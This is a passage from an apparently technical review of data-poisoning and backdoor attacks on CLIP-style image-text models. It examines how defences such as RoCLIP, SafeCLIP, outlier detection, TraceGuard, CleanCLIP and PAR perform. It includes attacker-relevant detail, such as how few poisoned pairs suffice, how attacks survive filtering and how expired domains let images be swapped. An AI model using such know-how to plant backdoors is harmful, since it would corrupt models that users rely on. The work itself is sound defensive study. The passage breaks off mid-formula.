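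Epoch length explains some of the disagreement at 0.01%. Bansal and colleagues trained on CC3M in batches of 128, which gives about 23,000 updates per epoch. RoCLIP's batches of 512 give about 2,000 updates per epoch on a million pairs. A poisoned pair that still lags after 2,000 updates may be well ahead after 23,000.

The argument for the premise is also incomplete, because poisoned pairs reinforce each other just as clean pairs of one category do. Hundreds of images with the same patch and captions about the same fruit form their own category, which is unusually easy to learn because the patch always looks the same. The model may well learn a handful of poisoned pairs more slowly than the clean data, but that won't necessarily hold for a few hundred.

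This poses a problem for RoCLIP, which with K = 3 trains on the planted captions for two full epochs before the first swap. If the patched dog image's embedding is already close to those of banana captions by then, the nearest caption in the pool will be about bananas and the swap will strengthen the attack. RoCLIP nevertheless worked in its researchers' tests, even at high poison rates. The augmentations may slow the alignment enough for the swaps to work, or they may provide most of the protection themselves. Measuring the similarity of planted pairs after two epochs with augmentations but without swaps would help distinguish these explanations.

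Swapping only in alternate epochs is also a problem for training runs that see each pair only a few times. A run with a single pass over its data would end before RoCLIP's first swap. Swapping in alternate batches would avoid this, but the encoders are barely trained at the beginning, so their matches are unreliable, which is why RoCLIP swaps only occasionally. A single pass still gives the poisoned pairs enough time to align. One pass over 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768 takes about 12,000 updates, six times as many as an epoch on CC1M.

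SafeCLIP does not need poisoned pairs to lag during ordinary training, but its warm-up has little margin for error. Without the slow contrastive pass, 12.28% of the poisoned pairs got into the safe set. With one pass the share was 0.09%, and with a second pass at the same tiny learning rate it rose to 6.8%. No targeted attack succeeded with a single pass at learning rates up to ten times higher, but this test is coarser because it counts the images the model mislabels, not the poisoned pairs that got into the safe set.

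### Why a self-supervised loss is not enough

SafeCLIP's separate training of images and captions is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the inputs alone. Bansal and colleagues used self-supervised learning more simply, by adding a self-supervised loss to the ordinary contrastive loss throughout pretraining on poisoned data. The added loss trains the model to give an image and an augmented copy of it similar embeddings, and does the same for captions.

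| Trigger | Success with contrastive loss only | Success with self-supervised loss added |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 90.72% |
| Blend | 99.45% | 99.16% |
| WaNet | 99.17% | 88.42% |
| Clean-label patch | 83.58% | 0.01% |

It failed against three of the four triggers because the contrastive loss still pulled patched images towards captions about bananas in every epoch. The self-supervised loss does not oppose this, because a patched dog image and its augmented copy can be close both to each other and to the banana captions. If the patch survives the augmentation, the model can even use it to match the two images.

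The clean-label attack is different because its images do show bananas, so the model can match them to their captions without using the patch. The extra loss may have pushed the model towards features that survive augmentation better. Bansal and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they trained one model per trigger.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman repeated the experiment on 100,000 pairs for the RoCLIP paper. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 75% to 25%, and that of backdoor attacks stayed at 49%. In the SafeCLIP paper, they cite this result as evidence that the extra loss can increase attack success, but their figures show no increase.

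In a similar RoCLIP experiment, with 90 patched pairs instead of 150, augmentations alone had cut backdoor success to 0.33%. The results probably differ because RoCLIP uses the augmented images in the contrastive loss, so a patch that has been cropped out cannot become linked to the caption. Bansal and colleagues kept the original images in the contrastive loss and used the augmented copies only in the additional loss.

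They also tried to unlearn the poison during pretraining. They used OpenAI's released CLIP to pick the 10,000 pairs with the lowest similarity, then trained their own model to push the image and text in each of those pairs apart. The selection included 64.66% of the 1,500 patched pairs, yet the attack still succeeded 99.89% of the time. About 530 poisoned pairs remained, and in the same team's experiments 75 were enough for a 95% success rate. Removing two thirds of the poison may therefore barely lower the attack's success rate, which is a good reason for SafeCLIP to begin with such a small safe set.

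### Later defences

Before training, *Semantic Shield* (2024) uses a language model to list things that each caption implies should be in the picture. Training then teaches the image encoder to match parts of the image to the items on the list, and gives less weight to pairs that match badly. The paper reports that this clearly outperforms earlier defences in several settings. Running a language model on every caption takes considerable compute for a dataset of hundreds of millions.

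A defence from 2025, OTCCLIP, keeps RoCLIP's pool but changes how it chooses a caption. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* argues that a single embedding for the whole image can hide the details that reveal a mismatch. OTCCLIP compares regions of the image with individual words. If $C_{uv}$ is one minus the similarity between region $u$ and word $v$, it looks for the cheapest way to assign regions to words:

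$$M=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

Here $T_{uv}$ is the share of the total that region $u$ sends to word $v$, and the shares must add up to a fixed amount for every region and every word. The full version adds a term that makes the minimum quicker to compute. The caption with the lowest $M$ becomes the substitute. Two further losses align regions with words and preserve the structure within each image and caption.

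On CC1M, OTCCLIP reduced the number of successful targeted attacks from 15 of 16 to none, and no backdoor succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. On COCO, 1 of 16 targeted attacks still succeeded. With the older kind of matching in place of the new one, 2 of 16 attacks succeeded instead of 0, a difference too small to show that the new matching stops attacks better.

In the same experiments, 9 of 16 targeted attacks succeeded against RoCLIP on CC1M. The RoCLIP paper had reported 2 successes with K = 3 and none with K = 2. A higher poison rate could explain part of the difference, but the OTCCLIP paper gives two different rates for its targeted attacks, 0.05% and 0.5%.

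Their accuracy comparison is also weaker than it looks. OTCCLIP scored 10.5% on ImageNet against 9.6% for undefended CLIP. But the figures for undefended CLIP match those in the RoCLIP paper almost exactly across ten datasets, so the researchers probably copied them. The RoCLIP models trained for 24 epochs, while OTCCLIP trained for 32. The SafeCLIP paper reuses several of the same baseline figures in its million-pair comparison and sets them against a model trained for 64 epochs.

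OTCCLIP also tested its defence against a trigger optimised to defeat it, and the attack succeeded 0% of the time. The paper does not report how often the trigger worked on an undefended model, so the attack may simply have been weak.

### What the defences cost to run

RoCLIP added about 6% to training time in its researchers' measurements, nearly all of it for the augmentations. The same team estimates that SafeCLIP adds 30%. SafeCLIP's extra work consists of five warm-up epochs, one slow contrastive pass, the equivalent of 0.35 epochs for the first sorting, and 0.1 epochs for each later sorting. These add up to 30% for a run of 32 epochs and 23% for one of 48. A run that makes only one pass over its data would take about seven and a half times as long with SafeCLIP as without it, and the model would learn from the captions of less than a fifth of CC3M.

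The OTCCLIP paper gives very different timings. An epoch took 83 minutes with RoCLIP, 127 with OTCCLIP and 251 with SafeCLIP. The researchers say SafeCLIP takes longest because it uses both the risky data and augmented copies of it, which almost doubles the amount of data. SafeCLIP's own researchers count such an epoch as no slower than an ordinary one. The total GPU-hours of a complete run with and without the defence would settle the matter, but neither team reports them.

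## Can poisoned pairs be found and removed before training?

A team could delete poisoned pairs and train normally on the rest, whereas RoCLIP and SafeCLIP keep the pairs and limit what the model learns from them. To delete them, the team must find a few hundred pairs among millions without knowing the trigger, the target class or the poison rate. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that general-purpose outlier tests detect such pairs better than methods designed for backdoors.

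### Outliers in a random batch

The defender first trains an ordinary CLIP model on the untrusted data, so "before training" means before training the final model. The defender then draws random batches of 2,048 pairs and measures how far each image's embedding is from its nearest neighbours among the other images and captions in the batch.

The sparse neighbourhoods that Huang and colleagues describe around poisoned images are partly a product of sampling. A backdoor pulls all triggered images together, so poisoned images should be close neighbours when they appear in the same batch. But at a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.2 poisoned pairs on average. A poisoned image therefore rarely shares a batch with another one, and the clean images around it are far away.

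The simplest score is the *k-distance*, the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. Most of the experiments use k = 16. A clean photograph of an unusual subject can also have a large k-distance, so the *simplified local outlier factor* (SLOF) compares an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours. With $d_k(q)$ for the k-distance of image $q$ and $N_k(q)$ for its k nearest neighbours,

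$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},\qquad \mathrm{DAO}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

The second score, *dimensionality-aware outlier detection* (DAO), raises each ratio to a power. The exponent is the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly neighbours accumulate as one looks further out. For points spread evenly over a surface it is 2, because doubling the radius brings in four times as many. Huang and colleagues estimate it from the distances $d_1,\dots,d_k$ to a point's k nearest neighbours:

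$$\mathrm{LID}=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{d_i}{d_k}\right)^{-1}$$

In an invented example, four clean images lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a poisoned one lies at 9. Here k is 2, and the LID is assumed to be 2 everywhere.

| Position | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (clean) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 (clean) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
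| 3 (clean) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 (poisoned) | 7 | 5.25 | 30.6 |

The neighbours of the poisoned image are at 3 and 2, with k-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is the average of 7/2 and 7/1. It ranks first on all three scores. The ranking is more useful than any fixed cut-off, because a DAO score above 1 is supposed to suggest an outlier, and the two clean images at the ends of the row score 4.

If the batch also contains poisoned images at 9.1 and 9.2, the k-distance of the one at 9 drops from 7 to 0.2. This is lower than that of any clean image, so the detector misses it. Raising k to 3 fixes this because the third-nearest neighbour is a clean image. By this reasoning, detection should fail once a batch contains more than k poisoned images.

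Huang and colleagues tested this with a patch trigger. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. The second column is calculated from the batch size.

| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs per batch | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
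| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scores do collapse at 10%, and a larger k restores them. But they hold up at 1% and 5%, where a batch usually contains more than 16 poisoned pairs, and the sampling argument does not explain why. Perhaps the triggered images in those models were less tightly packed than the argument assumes. In any case, an outsider is unlikely to supply 5% of a web-scale dataset. Non-random batches are a more practical risk. If a defender scored the data in order of web domain, all the images from an attacker's domain could land in the same batch.

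### How well the scores rank poison

The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for each attack on CC3M at the poison rates given earlier. The last two columns show SafeCLIP's detector, which treats a pair as suspicious if its image and caption have low similarity after the warm-up.

| Attack | DAO, ResNet-50 | DAO, ViT-B/16 | k-distance, ViT-B/16 | SafeCLIP, ResNet-50 | SafeCLIP, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
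| Patch | 99.9 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| Patch, clean-label | 97.1 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 |
| Blend | 99.9 | 84.5 | 99.7 | 57.0 | 47.6 |
| SIG | 99.7 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 82.2 | 61.4 |
| Nashville | 99.6 | 96.8 | 99.1 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| WaNet | 99.9 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 85.8 | 84.6 |
| BLTO | 99.9 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Three triggers, one target | 99.7 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
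| Targeted | 100.0 | 98.2 | 95.7 | 81.7 | 92.0 |

With a ResNet-50, DAO ranks almost all the poison above almost all the clean data. Its results are weaker with the vision transformer, especially for the clean-label attack, which rarely worked on that encoder. On the transformer, the simpler k-distance score beats DAO for five of the ten attacks, by 15 points for Blend. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on what remains.

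SafeCLIP's detector looks poor in this comparison, but SafeCLIP does not need to rank the whole dataset well. Poisoned pairs outside its small initial safe set do no harm until the set grows to include them.

Huang and colleagues also adapted two detectors from supervised learning. One, Anti-Backdoor Learning, flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training, on the theory that models learn backdoors quickly. Its AUC ranged from 24% to 65%. For the patch on a ResNet-50 it was 28%, so the poisoned pair had a higher average loss over the first ten epochs than the clean pair in 72% of comparisons. This fits RoCLIP's premise that poisoned pairs lag behind clean ones, but Bansal and colleagues found the opposite at the same poison rate. For the other attacks on that encoder, the AUC was between 47% and 64%, so the loss did little to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones.

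Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that still produces the model's original output. In supervised models, this part is unusually small for poisoned images because the trigger alone is enough. Huang and colleagues found it to be unusually large in CLIP, so they reversed the score. The reversed score reached at least 95% for every attack on the ResNet-50 except the clean-label one (49%). It reached only 8% for the patch attack on the transformer, so the original score would have worked well there. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't tell which version of the score to use.

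The results hold on other data, except for the clean-label attack. On CC12M, with a ResNet-50, DAO scored 89.7% for the clean-label attack and above 99% for every other attack. On RedCaps, it scored 89.1% for the clean-label patch and 93.8% for the ordinary patch.

The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker controls training and adds a loss term meant to lower the SLOF scores of poisoned images. Detection became slightly easier. This is only weak evidence of robustness, since the added term evidently did not have its intended effect.

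Scoring CC3M takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 for Cognitive Distillation. These times exclude training the first model, which takes about 100 GPU-hours. A defender who then trains a second model on the cleaned data uses roughly twice the compute of a normal training run. A first model trained on a random few million pairs might be enough to score the rest, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

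### Most of what a filter discards is clean

An AUC of 99.9% sounds close to perfect, but clean pairs outnumber poisoned ones by 10,000 to 1 at a poison rate of 0.01%. If $\pi$ is the poison rate, $t$ the share of poison that the filter removes and $f$ the share of clean data it removes, then the share of poison among the discarded pairs is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Huang and colleagues report the value of $f$ at which each detector catches 95% of the poison. The table applies their figures for DAO to a dataset of 3 million pairs.

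| Attack and encoder | Poisoned pairs | Clean data lost | Clean pairs lost | Poison among discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ResNet-50 | 300 | 0.28% | 8,400 | 3.3% |
| Blend, ResNet-50 | 3,000 | 0.03% | 900 | 76% |
| Three triggers, several targets, ResNet-50 | 3,000 | 4.3% | 129,000 | 2.2% |
| Patch, clean-label, ResNet-50 | 2,100 | 11.5% | 343,000 | 0.6% |
| Patch, ViT-B/16 | 3,000 | 30.3% | 909,000 | 0.3% |
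| Patch, clean-label, ViT-B/16 | 2,100 | 79.8% | 2.4 million | 0.08% |

These are best cases, because a defender who does not know which pairs are poisoned cannot tell where the 95% point lies and has to pick a percentage to discard. If 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned, discarding 1% of 3 million pairs removes 30,000 pairs, of which at most 300 (1%) are poisoned. Discarding 10% of 400 million pairs removes 40 million, of which at most 40,000 (0.1%) are poisoned.

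Catching 95% of poisoned pairs may not be enough either. If an attacker plants 1,500 pairs, 75 remain, and 75 were enough for a strong backdoor in experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The more pairs an attacker plants, the larger the share a filter has to catch.

Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of CC3M with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model on the rest. The patch, the clean-label patch and the targeted attack then had a success rate of 0%. WaNet, Blend, SIG and the three-trigger attack with one target succeeded less than 1% of the time. The success rate was higher for Nashville (9.6%) and for three triggers with several targets (15%), but adding self-supervised losses during retraining lowered these to 0.3% and 0.2%. For the patch alone, discarding 1% was enough.

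Removing a tenth of the data did little harm. Across the eight backdoors, ImageNet accuracy changed by −1.0 to +0.5 points in single training runs. The largest loss was in one of the multi-trigger models, whose linear-probe accuracy over seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. One reason the harm was small is that the removed pairs included junk, such as placeholder images that read "this image is no longer available" paired with captions for the missing pictures.

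A loss of 10% is therefore acceptable for a large general-purpose dataset, especially as the curators have usually thrown away far more. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of how curators filter such data, LAION-5B started from 50 billion pairs, nearly nine times as many as it kept. The same loss is harder to justify for a small specialist dataset, or if the model has to recognise rare things. An outlier test is likely to discard unusual clean photographs first, and losing them would barely change an average over common categories.

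### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the highest-scoring images by hand. Besides the placeholders, they found the 798 birthday-cake pictures mentioned earlier, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03% of the pairs, three times the usual poison rate for a patch backdoor. An outlier test can pick out a picture with 797 near-copies because a random batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one of them on average.

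To find out whether the pictures act as a backdoor, the researchers searched for a trigger that produces the caption. They pasted a pattern $\Delta$ onto ordinary images $x$ through a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of the pattern shows at each point:

$$x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

Over 250 steps, the search adjusted the pattern and the mask to make the altered images match the caption, with penalties for a large mask and an uneven pattern. (The published formula minimises the similarity to the caption, which would do the opposite, so it is probably missing a minus sign.) This search produced the triggers with success rates of 92.4% on the researchers' own model and 98.9% on the public OpenCLIP model.

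This shows that a single pattern can make these models match almost any picture to the cake caption. Huang and colleagues call the backdoor unintentional. The search does not prove that the 798 pictures are responsible. They were counted in CC3M, but the public model was trained on CC12M. The search also started from a picture of a cake, so the trigger may work simply because it looks like one. ImageNet has no birthday-cake class, so the researchers presumably added the cake caption to the list, and its success depends on the other captions there.

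A direct test would be to delete the 798 pairs, train another model and repeat the search from the same starting picture. If the new trigger worked nearly as well, the repeated pictures would not be the cause.

Whatever the answer about the cakes, the "clean" data in these experiments is only presumed clean. Bansal and colleagues say they assumed that the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022 was clean.

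### A less favourable test

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared several filters on the same attacks and got very different results for the outlier detector. The table shows the share of poisoned pairs that survived each filter in six attacks on image-text pretraining. The similarity filter removes the 5% of pairs whose image and caption match worst according to a pretrained CLIP. TraceGuard is the researchers' own method.

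| Attack | Similarity filter | Outlier detector | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.6% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Targeted | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| BadCLIP (optimised trigger) | 2.3% | 86.8% | 0.8% |
| BadCLIP++ | 73.7% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Concept confusion | 98.9% | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 6.3% | 100% | 8.7% |

For the patch attack, the outlier detector removed 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance. Huang and colleagues had reported an AUC of 99.9% for the same kind of attack. For the targeted attack and ToxicTextCLIP, the detector removed nothing because no pair's score crossed the cut-off, so those two results don't measure how well the scores ranked the pairs.

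The encoder may explain the result for the patch. The method works only if the model that supplies the embeddings has learned the trigger. Otherwise, it embeds a patched image of a dog like any other image of a dog. Most of these tests used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, far fewer than the 2.3 million that Huang and colleagues had, and a model trained on so little data may produce poor embeddings. The poison rate is a less likely cause, because the reported percentages imply a rate of about 0.5% for the patch, well within the range where the detector had worked before.

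TraceGuard looks for signs that an attacker has repeated a pattern across many pairs. It uses embeddings from OpenAI's released CLIP instead of training a model on the suspect data. One of its six measurements, *neighbour support*, finds the ten images most similar to a given image and checks how similar their captions are to that image's caption. A dog photo captioned "banana" has low support because its neighbours have captions about dogs. Other measurements count repeated phrases or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better. TraceGuard combines the measurements into five rankings, counts how many rank a pair in the top 10%, and automatically determines how much to remove.

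Over 19 attacks, including some on chatbots that accept images, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. These results may not hold for web-scale pretraining. On the 100,000-pair datasets, the implied poison rates run from about 0.2% to 1.5%, or 20 to 150 times the usual 0.01%. When Li and colleagues varied the rate for BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried between zero and 5%. Yet the table shows 0% survival at a rate that seems to have been about 0.3%, so the two tests probably differed in some way other than the poison rate. TraceGuard also removed 5 to 10% of the data in poison-free datasets from a single source, and 20% of the data in one with mixed sources.

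ToxicTextCLIP shows that an attack can still succeed after most of the poisoned pairs are removed. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of them, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, the success rate was 79.0% after removing only the detected poison and 1.6% after removing all of it. The percentages are consistent with a total of 900 planted pairs, of which 78 escaped detection.

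### What ordinary curation removes

Curators of web-scale datasets already discard most of what they collect, for reasons unrelated to attacks. For *LAION-400M* (2021), LAION dropped every pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a threshold it chose by looking at examples. A standard filter in *DataComp* keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity, or 384 million out of 1.28 billion.

A similarity filter works well against attacks that pair pictures with plainly false captions, as the table above shows. The 5% filter removed 97.4% of the patch poison and all of the targeted poison, and LAION's and DataComp's filters discard a much larger share of the data. But similarity filtering failed almost completely against concept confusion, and it gives little signal in a clean-label attack, where the captions are true. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman add that the right threshold varies between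 attacks and that the filter needs a clean CLIP model. *CLIP-CID* (2024), a study of how to train smaller CLIP models, notes that images containing visible text often score high even though they can be bad for training. Some curators mask the text before computing the score, according to *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024).

The timing of the filter matters more than the threshold if the attacker buys expired domains. Such an attacker swaps the images after LAION has filtered them, so users are protected only if they run the filter again on what they download.

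OpenAI's original dataset had a different safeguard, probably by accident. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that OpenAI searched for pairs matching about 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 for each, or 0.005% of the dataset's 400 million pairs. Even if every pair kept for "banana" were poisoned, the poison rate would be only half the usual 0.01%, unless the captions also matched other queries.

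Deduplication should catch some attacks and miss others, depending on what counts as a duplicate. Only pairs with the same URL and alt text were removed from LAION-400M, so copies of an image at different URLs survived. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a study of filtering DataComp, found many near-identical pairs still in it and removed those in which both the image and the text were duplicates. That method would remove nearly all the birthday cakes but do little against targeted poisoning, which repeats one photograph with many different captions. Removing duplicate images regardless of their captions would reduce those copies to one. A backdoor attack that adds a trigger to random photographs should survive either method, because the images share only the trigger.

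Another defense is to replace the original captions with machine-written ones. If a captioning model describes a patched image of a dog as a dog, the pair no longer links the patch to bananas, and any trigger phrase in the original text is gone too. A clean-label attack would survive, since the new caption for a patched image of a banana would still mention a banana. The defense also requires replacing nearly every caption. If a pipeline kept the original text for half of its pairs, an attacker who had planted 300 poisoned pairs would still have about 150.

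The conclusions about deduplication and machine-written captions are inferred from how the methods work. No published experiment appears to have measured how much planted poison survives either one. A team could measure this cheaply, without training a model, by planting known poisoned pairs in a raw dataset, running the usual curation and counting how many remain.

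## Can a backdoor be removed after training?

Filtering the training data does not help someone who has downloaded a finished model, or a team whose filter missed 75 poisoned pairs. They could train a new model from scratch, but few can afford that at the scale of OpenAI's CLIP. Fine-tuning the suspect model on a small set of clean data is cheaper. In most experiments that test this, the defender has the model's weights and the clean data but does not know the trigger or the target class.

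### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, CleanCLIP, in 2023. It fine-tunes the model with two losses at once. One is the ordinary contrastive loss. The other is the self-supervised loss that had failed against three of four triggers when the same researchers added it to pretraining on poisoned data. With $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ for the embeddings of altered copies of the j-th image and caption,

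$$\mathcal{L}_{SS}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{CleanCLIP}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{SS}$$

The first sum matches images to their altered copies and the second does the same for captions, so neither compares an image with a caption. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, default to 1.

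For the main test, the researchers took the models they had pretrained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs and fine-tuned them on 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs. They also fine-tuned with each loss separately. The table gives attack success rates. Its last row gives clean accuracy averaged over the four models.

| Trigger | No defence | Contrastive loss only | Self-supervised loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
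|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.46% |
| Blend | 99.45% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 99.17% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Clean-label patch | 83.58% | 70.12% | 0.9% | 11.08% |
| Clean accuracy | 18.9% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 18.5% |

The contrastive loss alone fails because the clean pairs contain no triggers. The poisoned model already matches these pairs well, so the loss changes it little and never penalises its response to a patch. The self-supervised loss alone removes the backdoor but reduces accuracy by a third, because nothing keeps the images close to their captions while the two encoders change. Using both losses preserves accuracy and removes most of the backdoor. A clean model would score about 0%, so in three of the four cases CleanCLIP weakened the backdoor without eliminating it.

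It is less obvious why the self-supervised loss affects a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Bansal and colleagues argue that learning about images and captions separately breaks the link between the trigger and the target text. As evidence, they report that the average similarity between a photograph and its triggered copy rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, close to the 0.8 of a clean model. But the triggered photographs also became more similar to ordinary photographs of bananas, from 0.25 to 0.75. If fine-tuning made the model represent all images more similarly, that would account for part of both increases. The researchers do not report the similarity of unrelated photographs in the repaired model, which would show whether this happened.

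### How much clean data, and which settings?

CleanCLIP worked much less well against patches when the researchers used less clean data.

| Trigger | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 53.0% | 50.3% | 10.5% |
| Clean-label patch | 27.5% | 20.3% | 11.1% |
| Blend | 5.9% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| WaNet | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Every run lasted ten epochs, so training on 100,000 pairs instead of 10,000 also meant about 16,000 updates instead of 1,600. Training for longer on 10,000 pairs might have worked just as well. The blend results probably reflect variation between runs more than the amount of data, since attack success rose between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs. The paper also reports both 7.2% and 9.8% for what appears to be the same experiment.

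The clean pairs do not have to come from the pretraining dataset, but their source affects the result unpredictably. With 100,000 pairs from COCO, the patch attack succeeded 29.3% of the time and the blend attack never succeeded. With the same number from SBU Captions, another set of captioned photographs, the patch attack succeeded 2.5% of the time and the blend attack 19.7%. Clean accuracy fell from about 19% to 15% with either source.

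Raising the weight on the self-supervised loss, $\lambda_2$, from 0.5 to 8 steadily lowered the success rate of the blend attack and hardly changed clean accuracy. At a weight of 8, the patch attack succeeded 7.7% of the time. The backdoor was also easier to remove when the attacker had planted fewer poisoned pairs, with attack success rates of 3.7% for 300 pairs and 2.4% for 75.

These experiments rely on information that a real defender would not have. Bansal and colleagues write that their settings for COCO and SBU Captions, which include a learning rate 50 times the usual one, gave the best outcomes. Choosing settings by attack success requires knowing the trigger. A defender can measure only clean accuracy, which was almost the same whether the patch attack succeeded 53% or 10% of the time.

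### OpenAI's model, and fine-tuning with labels

CleanCLIP also worked on a more useful model. Bansal and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in OpenAI's released CLIP by fine-tuning it, then applied CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs. Attack success fell from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.0%. The model had learned this backdoor in only five epochs of fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about removing one learned during pretraining.

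A user who needs only a fixed set of categories can remove the backdoor more thoroughly by discarding the text encoder and fine-tuning the image encoder as an ordinary classifier. When the researchers did this with 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 50 per class, the patch, blend and WaNet attacks succeeded 0% of the time and the clean-label attack 0.17%. Accuracy rose to about 41%, because the model now had labels to learn from.

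Labelled data alone does not explain this, because the patch still fooled a linear probe trained on clean labels. The probe leaves the encoder frozen, so changing the encoder evidently removed the backdoor, and it may have removed much else. With only 5,000 labelled photographs, attack success was also 0%, but accuracy was 12.7%, lower than the poisoned model had achieved without any labels. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have lost much of what it learned in pretraining. The repaired model also works only for the categories in its training labels, so its owner loses zero-shot classification and text search.

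### A different pretraining loss

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP only on models pretrained with the plain contrastive loss. Several later variants of CLIP add a self-supervised loss to pretraining because it makes them more accurate. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether CleanCLIP can also repair these models.

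Verma and colleagues pretrained models on poisoned versions of CC3M and of a dataset twice that size, some with the contrastive loss alone and some with both losses, and then applied CleanCLIP to each. CleanCLIP removed the backdoor from the models trained with the contrastive loss alone, but on those trained with both losses it could not do so without a large drop in accuracy, even after an extensive search for better settings.

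One plausible reason is that these models were already pretrained with the two losses CleanCLIP uses. Pretraining on poisoned data reduced both losses while leaving the backdoor in place, so fine-tuning with the same losses would change the model little. This would also explain why plain contrastive fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor from models pretrained with only the contrastive loss.

The result limits what one can conclude from a successful repair. OpenAI's CLIP used the plain contrastive loss, so testing a defence on it does not cover the difficult case, however large the model is. A removal method needs testing on at least one model pretrained with both losses. The comparison should also hold clean accuracy fixed, because almost any method can erase a backdoor if it damages the model enough.

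Verma and colleagues also tested CleanCLIP with a few poisoned pairs in the defender's supposedly clean fine-tuning data, and it still repaired the plain contrastive models.

### Moving the model away from its poisoned state

CleanCLIP's second weakness lies in the altered copies of images it uses. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, suspected that its heavy distortions work against random-noise triggers because the distortions resemble noise. They poisoned CLIP with regular patterns, such as stripes or a visible watermark, and found that a striped patch still succeeded 62.3% of the time after CleanCLIP. Increasing the weight of the self-supervised loss did not help, even when it was high enough to reduce accuracy. Adding stripes to the distortions let CleanCLIP remove a striped overlay but not a text watermark, so a defender would have to guess the kind of trigger in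 advance.

Their alternative, PAR, uses no strong distortions. It pushes the model away from its poisoned state while the contrastive loss on clean pairs restores its normal abilities. PAR keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and measures how far the embeddings have moved. If $I_j^P$ is the frozen model's embedding of the j-th image, the average squared distance is

$$S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^{P}\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\langle I_j,I_j^{P}\rangle$$

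This is 0 at the start and would be 2 if every embedding had become perpendicular to its old one. With $S_T$ for the same quantity computed on captions and $\theta$ for a chosen threshold, the loss is

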